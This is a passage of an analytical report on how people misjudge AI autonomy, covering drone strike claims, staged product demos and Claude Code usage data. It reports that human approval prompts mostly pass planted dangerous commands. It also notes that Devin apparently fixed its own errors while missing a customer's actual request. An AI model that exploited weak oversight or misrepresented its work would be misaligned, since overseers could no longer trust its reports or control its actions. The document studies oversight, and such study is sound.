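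The New York Times headline *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) kept the uncertainty. NPR's story, carried by WRVO as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, kept it only in the text, where the second paragraph notes that the UN experts had not explicitly said the drone killed anyone. Business Insider's headline, which EurAsian Times reproduced, described a "rogue killer drone" that had hunted a human target "without being instructed to". Military Africa (2021) went further and stated as fact that the drone had killed a person on its own.

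The word "rogue" in the headline is wrong on any reading of the UN report. Even if the Kargu-2 selected its own targets, people had programmed it to attack and sent it to the battlefield to do so. The headline therefore overstates the drone's autonomy in the decision to attack. The public evidence doesn't show whether a person or the drone chose a particular target, so we don't know whether the headline overstates its autonomy in that choice too. Most of the other coverage was unsupported but not necessarily false.

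Many specialists were more cautious than the headlines. Zachary Kallenborn, who wrote the Bulletin's article, told The New York Times that it was unclear whether the drone had been allowed to select its target. He said the UN report "heavily implies, but does not state" that the drone harmed someone while acting autonomously. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that armies had already used loitering munitions in several conflicts, and that the report did not make clear how much human oversight there was. According to Utrecht University, Jack McDonald of King's College London observed that some people call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" while others call them loitering munitions. The panel's choice of the more alarming name may have led to much of the news coverage.

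Some of the scepticism could lead observers to attribute too little autonomy to these drones. *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine*, on the blog geopolemic, accuses Franke and others of setting the standard too high, and argues that "autonomous" doesn't mean "sentient", just as "stealth" doesn't mean "invisible". It is right about the word, because a drone that finds and attacks people inside an area its operator has chosen is autonomous at a very important stage, even though it has no mind and people launched it. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that such questions of definition won't get easier and that it is time to settle them.

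### Who chooses the target and who steers

Many of these disagreements are easier to follow if we separate choosing a target from steering toward it. A remote operator flies a drone such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and decides when it fires. Other drones steer themselves to a target a person has picked, usually so they can finish an attack when the enemy jams their radio signals. A few weapons select their own targets. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches an area for enemy radar transmitters and dives into them.

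| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | Who steers the final approach | Can it strike without a radio link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown | A person | A person | Usually not |
| Steers itself to a chosen target | A person | The drone | Yes |
| Selects its own targets | The drone, within limits that people set | The drone | Yes |

A drone that needs no data link doesn't necessarily select its own targets, because a person may have chosen the target before the link was lost. In the UN panel's description, only the word "find" suggests that the weapon searched for targets itself.

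The Turkish sources all deny that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya. Özgür Güleryüz, the chief executive of the drone's manufacturer, STM, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before it happens. According to EurAsian Times, he said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. Anonymous Turkish military sources gave a similar account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*. They confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya multiple times, and said the drones reached the target area autonomously but operators then decided whether to strike.

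In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Turkish official Demir acknowledged that Turkey could field an autonomous attack capability but said its forces didn't use the drone that way. He also said that humans controlled navigation to the target. That seems to contradict the other two accounts, unless he meant that people supervised the drone while it flew itself.

None of these sources is neutral. Turkey had been accused of breaking an arms embargo, and STM advertised the Kargu-2 as a drone that customers could use autonomously or manually. STM had a reason to emphasise autonomy to buyers and human control to journalists. Güleryüz may also have been describing a different mode from the one the UN panel described, since an operator can't cancel an attack by a drone that has no data link. The military sources were probably in the best position to know what happened, but their account is hard to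 check because they are anonymous.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu thinks that people arguing over the first death by an autonomous weapon are missing more important questions. A commander might lawfully send a target-selecting drone into an area with no civilians. But the drone would also have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, and the UN experts had described attacks on retreating troops. People can ask whether the Kargu-2 is capable of this even if they don't know which mode anyone used in Libya.

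### Claims from Ukraine in 2026

In June 2026, New Scientist published a claim from inside the defence industry that drones had attacked targets without human supervision. Craig Smith recounts in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that this happened about two years earlier, during a test in the war between Ukraine and Russia, when quadcopters flew towards the front line, switched into an AI mode called "Terminator", and then searched for and attacked targets. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), two Russian soldiers died. The systems Smith had examined in March could navigate and complete a strike despite jamming, but a person still had to choose the target.

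The interview with a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry is stronger evidence than the UN panel had in Libya, because it describes what the drones did and not just what they could do. But it is still only a claim. Smith added "if accurate" and Small Wars Journal wrote "if true", while Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, called the deaths "confirmed" based on the same interview. Someone involved can reveal a secret test in an interview, but that isn't independent confirmation.

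Russian records or video might establish that two soldiers died that day, but showing that no person chose them as targets would require the drones' software settings and flight logs, or recordings of radio traffic between the drones and their operators. The developers and the military unit are the most likely to have that evidence, and outsiders would have to trust that nobody had altered it.

The incentives also differed from those in the Libyan case, because STM had reasons to deny that its drone attacked autonomously, whereas some Ukrainian developers have reasons to advertise autonomous attacks. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants them changed. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that will need people only at the last step, and a successful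 test could help the case for removing people from that step too. These incentives don't prove that the story is false, but they are a reason to ask for the logs.

Even if the account is accurate, people made important decisions. The interviewee said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" in a particular area, which implies that somebody had chosen the area and accepted the consequences for anyone in it. The drones would have selected and attacked individuals autonomously, but they would not have decided where to search. This was also only one test, and a reader who concluded from it that Ukraine's drones generally choose whom to kill would overestimate the autonomy of the many that still depend on a person to select the target.

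AInauten's *The three words that will decide whether robots can kill people* notes that the Ukrainian account of a more recent Russian drone strike rests on Ukraine's own analysis of the wreckage and is hard to verify independently. A processor and image-recognition software in a crashed drone are good evidence that it could recognise targets, but only a surviving log would show whether it did so on that flight. Ideally, an outside laboratory would examine the parts, because Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

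### Air-defence crews with little real control

A drone that seems to have attacked by itself makes a more obvious news story than a soldier who approved an attack but had little opportunity to question the machine's recommendation. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, studies the second situation in systems that shoot down aircraft and missiles. Armies and navies have used automation in these systems for decades because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. Software detects, tracks and classifies objects and ranks the threats, and a human operator either authorises the attack or can stop it.

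Bode and Watts argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the system's judgment instead of just trusting it. In practice, at least one of these conditions is often missing, which leaves operators with only nominal control.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an enemy anti-radar missile, and the plane's identification signal wasn't working. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that the army had trained operators to trust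 the software.

Patriot's software identified the plane, and the crew had little with which to challenge the identification. Of the four stages of a task, the system handled two, gathering and analysing information, and strongly influenced a third, the decision. Calling Patriot a human-operated weapon was correct, but someone told that soldiers launched the missile might suppose that they had also identified the plane and judged it hostile, and so underestimate how much the system did.

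Humans sometimes play a larger part. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Bode and Watts also discuss this disaster, as an example of how hard it is to work with a complex system under pressure. It is a poor example of under-attribution, because the crew made the fatal judgment and would have done better to trust the system's data.

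These cases can't show how often air-defence crews have only nominal control, because Bode and Watts concentrated on systems and incidents with a public record. Reporters rarely hear about false alarms that operators overrule without incident. Armies also have little reason to publish how often crews reject a system's proposed targets, or how often those rejections are correct.

### Targets approved in seconds

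In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a program the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the program rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

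According to the officers, those 20 seconds were mainly for confirming that the target was male. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the people Lavender marked as militants were misidentified. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. If the officers' account is right, a person approved the targets but the program did most of the identifying, so anyone who took the approval for an investigation underestimated how autonomous the system was.

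The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It said these analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Both sides agree that a human was involved but disagree about what the human did. Rules that require an independent examination concern granted autonomy, while the officers were describing exercised autonomy, so the rules could exist as the military says and still have been ignored. But six anonymous officers can't establish how every unit worked, and a 20-second approval may follow hours of work by someone else. The officers said that nobody required them to review the raw intelligence, which the military's reply contradicts. The military could settle much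 of the dispute by releasing records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

The title of Abraham's article errs in the opposite direction by calling Lavender "the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree". The officers said that commanders decided to rely on the program, set the score at which a person became a target, and determined how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. They said that number was at one time as high as 15 or 20 for a junior militant.

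## Product demonstrations and hidden human work

Companies choose what outsiders see of their systems. A product demonstration can mislead even when all of its footage is genuine, because viewers use it to judge how the product will behave when it isn't being filmed.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Failed attempts are the easiest thing to omit from a product video. Suppose a robot can load a dishwasher on one try in five. If its makers film ten tries, they have an 89% chance of getting at least one success, and people who see only that clip will think the robot is reliable. The makers also choose the task, so viewers may believe that a robot shown folding towels can fold shirts too. If the makers put every cup in the position the robot was set up for, viewers may believe it would work in their own kitchens.

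Editing a demonstration video makes the system look faster than it is, and can also hide human intervention. In April 2024 the app-building company Builder.ai released a video of its code generator that cut straight to the finished code. *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* reports that former engineers confirmed to The Pragmatic Engineer that the cut left out a few minutes when the system was running.

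When a person helps off screen, viewers misjudge the demonstration itself, because they credit the system with that person's work. The other omissions mostly lead viewers to overestimate what the system can do outside the demonstration. For example, the robot may have loaded the dishwasher alone but be unable to do so reliably or in another room. Hidden help is hard to spot even from close by. In the Connect 4 experiment, 12 of 29 people judged a robot autonomous while its operator sat in a booth behind them.

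Demonstrations can also make a product look less autonomous than it is. A company that wants to reassure buyers might show an employee approving each of an agent's actions, even though most customers will switch the approvals off.

### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition Labs launched Devin, which it called "the first AI software engineer". The company said Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a freelancing website, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*. One video appeared to show Devin completing such a job by installing and running an existing machine-learning project. Few people could test the claim because Cognition at first gave access only to a select group, as Futurism's *Blame Devin* recounts.

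Carl Brown, a software engineer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the customer's request and the project's public code. The customer had asked for setup instructions, which Devin did not deliver. Some of the files Devin repaired on screen did not exist in the project, so Devin had apparently created them and was correcting its own mistakes. The documentation already explained how to run the project. Within a month of the launch, 80 Level reported that critics had accused Cognition of lying.

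Brown did not allege that a person had secretly operated Devin. Viewers who thought it worked alone may have been right, but they were wrong to assume that it had finished the job because it had done so much, since an agent can be highly autonomous and still do the wrong thing.

At the launch, Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, so it failed on about 86%. The research group Answer.AI later gave Devin more than 20 tasks of its own and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. TweakTown covered them under the headline *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. With about 20 tasks, the true failure rate could be anywhere from roughly 62% to 97%, and the tasks differed from those in SWE-bench. Even so, Cognition's SWE-bench result was a much better guide to Devin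 than the company's video.

Those results are now out of date. By late 2026, the best coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone for longer stretches than they used to, as Anthropic's records of Claude Code showed. Anyone who still judges them by Devin's first video will underestimate them.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and planning a private language. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were fake.

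Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes a language model on a schedule and has it read files describing its personality and memories. People write the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics, and the agent then posts and replies without further instructions, which *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls "delegated agency". People therefore influence nearly everything such an agent does, but may not choose or even read a particular post.

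The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The ratio of 88 agents per owner is based on registrations, and anyone could register thousands of agents with a simple program and never use them. The ratio also doesn't measure how closely owners directed the agents that did post. If anything, a person with 88 busy agents would have little time to supervise each one.

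Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human direction from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook typically woke every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. If its owner tells it to post right away, the intervals become less even. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, and classed agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

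| Li's category | Authors | Share of those classified | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The 54.8% figure is the share of accounts with at least five posts that were human-influenced. Autonomous accounts typically posted about twice as often per day as human-influenced ones, so the figure does not show that people directed most of the activity on Moltbook.

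Uneven timing can also occur without human prompting. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) points out that an agent may decide not to post when it wakes, may respond to a mention, or may stop because its owner's laptop is off. An agent that posts 21 times, every four hours except for one two-day gap when its owner closes the laptop, would score above 1.5. Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though nobody had prompted any of its posts. The method can also miss human influence, since a person could schedule prompts at regular intervals.

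Li had no posts of known origin and relied mainly on a shutdown after a security breach to validate the method. Every owner then had to log their agents back in. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. That suggests the owners of irregular agents were paying closer attention, but not that they wrote or ordered the posts. Li also attributes a later rise in regular posting to those agents needing no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the statement that every owner had to log in again.

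Lewis used much shorter intervals between comments to argue that some agents were automated. One, eudaemon_0, made 6,224 comments in 11 days, including two of over 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody could have typed those by hand. But Li found similar sub-second gaps among four accounts that produced 32% of the comments in the early data, and attributed them to a person running scripts. Fast posting shows that software posted the text, but not whether a person supplied the text or ordered the batch.

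Li and Lewis seem to disagree about the same agent. Li traces the talk of consciousness to a 28 January post about "error correction" in several fields, and classifies its author's timing as irregular. The post appears to be by Dominus. Lewis found that Dominus published a 601-character comment that night, 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software probably wrote and posted Dominus's comments, but the agent's owner may still have suggested the subject. Determining whether the owner did would require the owner's instructions and the agent's files.

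Li's conclusion about the viral stories is reasonable but not certain. None of the six themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent, and four showed signs of human involvement. The site's own instructions had suggested another theme, agents' stories about "my human". People who took these themes for spontaneous machine culture probably overestimated the agents' autonomy.

Some of the corrections went too far. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a passage from MIT Technology Review in which Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". This describes how owners set up their agents, but it is wrong about any post an agent wrote on a scheduled run, replying to a stranger while its owner slept.

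Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders (Fortune, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which followed the site until 6 October, found that activity declined slowly after the first few weeks and that many registered accounts were inactive or not autonomous.

### The shopping app Nate

Nate was an app that offered to complete purchases on any shopping website with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) summarises the allegations. Saniger is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

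Saniger told investors that Nate could "transact online without human intervention", except in a few difficult cases. Prosecutors allege that its real automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* reports that the indictment also mentions contractors in Romania. Saniger allegedly used his claims about automation to help raise more than $40 million.

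Customers could not have discovered this from the result, because the shoes would arrive whether software or a person had filled in the order form. If the indictment is right, many employees couldn't have either, because Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told people the rate was a trade secret. Waymo also called its remote-assistance figures trade secrets, so calling a figure a trade secret is poor evidence of fraud on its own. But it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the company is hiding poor performance.

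Prosecutors also say that in autumn 2021 Saniger had engineers build simple bots to handle some purchases. A purchase completed by a bot needed no human worker, so customers and investors who thought it was automatic were right, even if the investors wrongly believed that Nate's advanced AI had done it.

The Information reported on the allegedly concealed human labour in 2022, three years before the charges, according to Fortune (2025).

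### Amazon's checkout-free shops

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave, and cameras and sensors work out the bill. In May 2023 The Information revealed that in mid-2022 a team of over 1,000 people in India had been labelling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Few people noticed the story until about a year later, when it went viral in a distorted form, in which Amazon had simply moved its cashiers to India, where they watched people shop. The story's reporter complained about the distortion in The Information's *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s 'Just Walk Out' Feature*.

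Amazon disputed the reported number of staff supporting its Just Walk Out technology but acknowledged that staff labelled footage and validated some transactions. It also said its associates "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", in a statement quoted in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*.

Labeling video to improve a system affects its autonomy differently from checking its results. A worker who labels last month's video does nothing for today's customer, while one who checks an uncertain bill before the customer is charged takes part in that sale. Amazon denies that workers watch shoppers live but admits that they check recorded video in some cases.

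Staff reportedly reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 transactions in 2022, though Tabla notes that this figure came from one unnamed source and that Amazon disputed it. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't mean that people produced 70% of the bills. If reviewers changed only 10 of the 700, the system was getting nearly all of them right under heavy supervision, whereas if they changed 400, it depended on the reviewers. A reader who took 70% as the share of work done by people could have badly underestimated the system's autonomy.

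Shoppers who believed that no one was involved overestimated the system's autonomy, though perhaps not by much. They may also have overestimated how easily it could work elsewhere, because a shop prepared for the system can look like any other to the people inside. Explaining why Amazon was removing the system from its large grocery stores, a spokesman told Fortune (2024) that changes to store layout and product selection would require significant retraining.

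### A home robot with an operator

The robotics company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores. When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried it before the launch, a remote operator controlled everything it did, according to TBPN Digest (2025). The operators wear virtual-reality headsets, and their work also provides training data for the robot's software, as Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes.

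1X did not conceal this. DroneXL (2025) described its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as "refreshingly candid" with Stern. In its published answers to customers, the company says that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a 1X expert to guide it through unfamiliar tasks. But "by default" describes a setting and does not indicate how many chores the robot can finish in that setting.

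Stern's test of NEO showed what the robot's body can do but not what its software can do, because an operator performed every movement. The test therefore doesn't support DroneXL's conclusion from the launch that NEO couldn't do any of its advertised chores alone. To test that, Stern would have needed to give NEO the same chores with the operator disconnected.

*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, February 2026) still described NEO as needing help. 1X planned to deliver the robot by December, and the company's website showed it vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher. OODA Loop reported that 1X had not specified which functions would be autonomous at launch. So a buyer can know that human operators exist without knowing whether NEO needs one to fold laundry. The Robot Report suggests that 1X embrace remote work as the product and be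 open about when a person is in control.

### The 700 engineers of Builder.ai

Stories of fake AI were already familiar when Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, and a new one about the company spread fast. People Matters' *AI fraud* reported as fact that 700 Indian engineers had written code by hand while customers believed the company's AI assistant, Natasha, was writing it.

The Pragmatic Engineer had also repeated the claim, but retracted it after interviewing former employees. They said about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used the language models GPT and Claude. The Financial Times traced the viral claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting.

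The claim was also implausible. A person posing as a code generator would need perhaps 10 to 30 minutes for each reply, and customers would soon become suspicious. By 2024, anyone hired to do it would have got faster results by asking a language model, and the system would then have been using AI.

However, Builder.ai did rely on many people. Outsourcing firms in several countries, including India, supplied 500 to 1,000 developers to work on its customers' apps, which is probably where the number 700 came from. The company was building more than 500 apps in 2024, so it had at most about two outside developers for each. It had not hidden them entirely, since a 2021 promotion has Natasha promising to build apps with "my network of geeks".

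People who believed the viral story underestimated how autonomous the code generator was. People who read only the correction's headline could make the opposite mistake and assume that AI built the apps without much help. The former employees had reason to defend the technology because they feared the story would damage their careers, but their account is detailed and they acknowledge the outside developers.

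Builder.ai's alleged deception was about its revenue. The company had told investors to expect $220 million in 2024 and later cut the figure to about $55 million, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. It is easy to believe that a company suspected of inventing sales also faked its AI, but the first allegation is not evidence for the second.

### From known cases to a rate

These cases show that companies can mislead people about autonomy in several ways, and that critics can too. They don't show how often this happens, because the total number of demonstrations is unknown. Misleading demonstrations are overrepresented among the known cases because accurate ones rarely make the news, but they are also undercounted because successful concealment is never discovered.

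The exposures also depended on luck. Brown could look up the customer's request and the project's code, and Wiz found an open database. When a company demonstrates a private task on private software, outsiders have nothing to compare with the video. To estimate how often demonstrations mislead viewers, researchers would have to pick demonstrations at random, including ones nobody suspects, and obtain the complete recordings and logs for each.

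For a single product, a few specific questions would do more than asking whether it is "really AI".

| Case | Questions that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|
| Devin | How many jobs did it attempt? What did this customer ask for, and did the customer accept the result? |
| Moltbook | What triggered this post, and what had the owner told the agent to write about? |
| Nate | Of the last 1,000 purchases, how many did a person complete? |
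| Just Walk Out | What share of bills did staff check before charging the customer, and how many did they change? |
| NEO | Who controlled the robot in this clip? Which chores can it finish with no operator connected? |
| Builder.ai | Who wrote the code in the finished app, and how much of it did people rewrite? |

It also matters who *could* have intervened. A company may truthfully say that nobody touched the controls in the published take, even if an operator was ready to take over and had done so in the three previous takes. Disconnecting the operator and fixing the number of attempts in advance would keep any failure in the record.

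## Usage data and developers' figures on AI agents

AI companies can see what their agents do for ordinary customers, so their records are less selective than product videos. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of two sets of records. One came from people using its coding agent, Claude Code, and let the researchers follow whole sessions. The other was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's model Claude. The researchers could not link these calls into sessions.

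### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The rise to over 45 minutes described in the first section was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That rise partly reversed after mid-January 2026.

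Anthropic summarised the rise as "Claude Code is working autonomously for longer", but this was true only of the longest turns. Turn length at nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so an observer with an accurate impression of a typical turn in October would still have been right in January.

Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that a typical session had about four turns. If the longest turns were spread evenly, only about one session in 250 would include one. Someone who saw only the 45-minute figure could therefore overestimate how often people leave the agent to work alone.

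The 45-second figure misleads in the other direction, because a median gives a quick answer the same weight as a long job. Suppose an agent takes ten turns, nine lasting 45 seconds each and one lasting 20 minutes. The median is 45 seconds, but the agent has spent about three-quarters of its working time in one uninterrupted stretch. The Decoder reported both the median and the extreme, which is better than reporting only one, but readers still can't tell how much of the work happens in long turns.

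Both figures also leave out non-interactive use, where no user is there to interrupt. In the follow-up study, Anthropic called this "a substantial share of activity". The length of a turn also doesn't show whether anyone was watching, since a user may read every line during a 40-minute turn or walk away during a 40-second one.

### Approving less and interrupting more

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they chose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

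Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, and Anthropic thinks this is because they have changed how they supervise. A user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run has to step in when something goes wrong. An observer who saw only the approvals might conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising, or from the interruptions alone that they supervised more closely. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also bring harder tasks.

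Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than checking its work. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help.

People also make decisions when the agent asks them to. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A count of user interruptions would miss those choices and understate the user's involvement.

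The follow-up study measured the division of decisions more directly, across about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to count it as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. It is therefore accurate to say of the same sessions both that people direct Claude Code and that Claude Code makes most of the decisions about how to do the work.

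### What "a human in the loop" can mean

Of the tool calls in the sample, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these classifications from the text surrounding each call. When Anthropic's researchers checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a message from someone who isn't directing the agent, for example when the agent's job is to moderate that message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

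However, a customer's employees may review some of the remaining 27% of actions later, where Anthropic can't see it. The 73% figure may therefore be too high an estimate of how often someone was directing the agent, and too low an estimate of how often someone eventually checked its work.

The 73% and the 0.8% together don't establish that people oversee nearly everything that matters. Anywhere from none to all of the about 8,000 irreversible actions could be among the about 270,000 calls without apparent human involvement. Human involvement was also less common in the hardest tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%).

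Because the sample counts actions rather than agents, an agent that makes 500 small edits has 500 times the weight of one that sends a single email. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Some actions may not have been real. Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades Claude ordered ever took place.

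Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a later study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations by three independent groups, who found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. This suggests that people don't use AI only for trivial jobs, though they may still check the results carefully.

### Approvals that rarely stop anything

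A human approval requirement counts as a safeguard in the February figures whether or not the human reads what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment.

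In one experiment, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor took part in what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, the basis of Claude Code's "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

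The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. But even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. Many of the approvals behind the February figures may therefore have been oversight in name only. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

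On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The classifier now checks each action for these users unless they choose another setting. Anyone who quotes the February approval figures as current will probably underestimate how much Claude Code does without a human check.

Auto mode also shows that more autonomy doesn't always mean more danger. It has software do a check that a person used to do, which makes Claude Code more autonomous, but Anthropic's tests suggest that it also makes Claude Code less likely to cause damage.

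### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure called the time horizon. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects interpreting this figure as the length of time the model could work alone, which is an easy mistake to make.

To calculate a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled professionals to do it. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

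chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The agent's own working time doesn't appear in the formula.

Anthropic compared METR's figure of five hours, which is how long a task would take a person, with the 99.9th percentile of turn length in its own data, which was about 42 minutes. It warned that the two were not directly comparable, but still concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The difference between the figures can't support that conclusion, because agents that complete a task are typically several times faster than people. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, roughly the length of the turn Anthropic reported.

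Anthropic's internal records are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these figures don't show how much further employees could have reduced their interventions.

An agent is expected to fail half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so people can't assume they can hand over every shorter task. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, and none involves a conversation with a human. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks. Estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. An agent that needs half as many interventions may not save half the human labour, because its remaining failures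 may be harder to fix.

The time horizon can also lead people to underestimate autonomy. An agent with a one-hour horizon could work unattended through a thousand separate one-hour problems, failing at many of them, because the horizon doesn't limit how long the agent can run.

Developers and journalists sometimes confuse how long a task would take a person with how long an agent works on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes METR as finding that a later model "could work for" at least 16 hours, although METR had measured the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take a person. Fortune (2026) referred to tasks at OpenAI that "took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI had meant tasks that would take a person that long.

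### Claude's 90% of Anthropic's code

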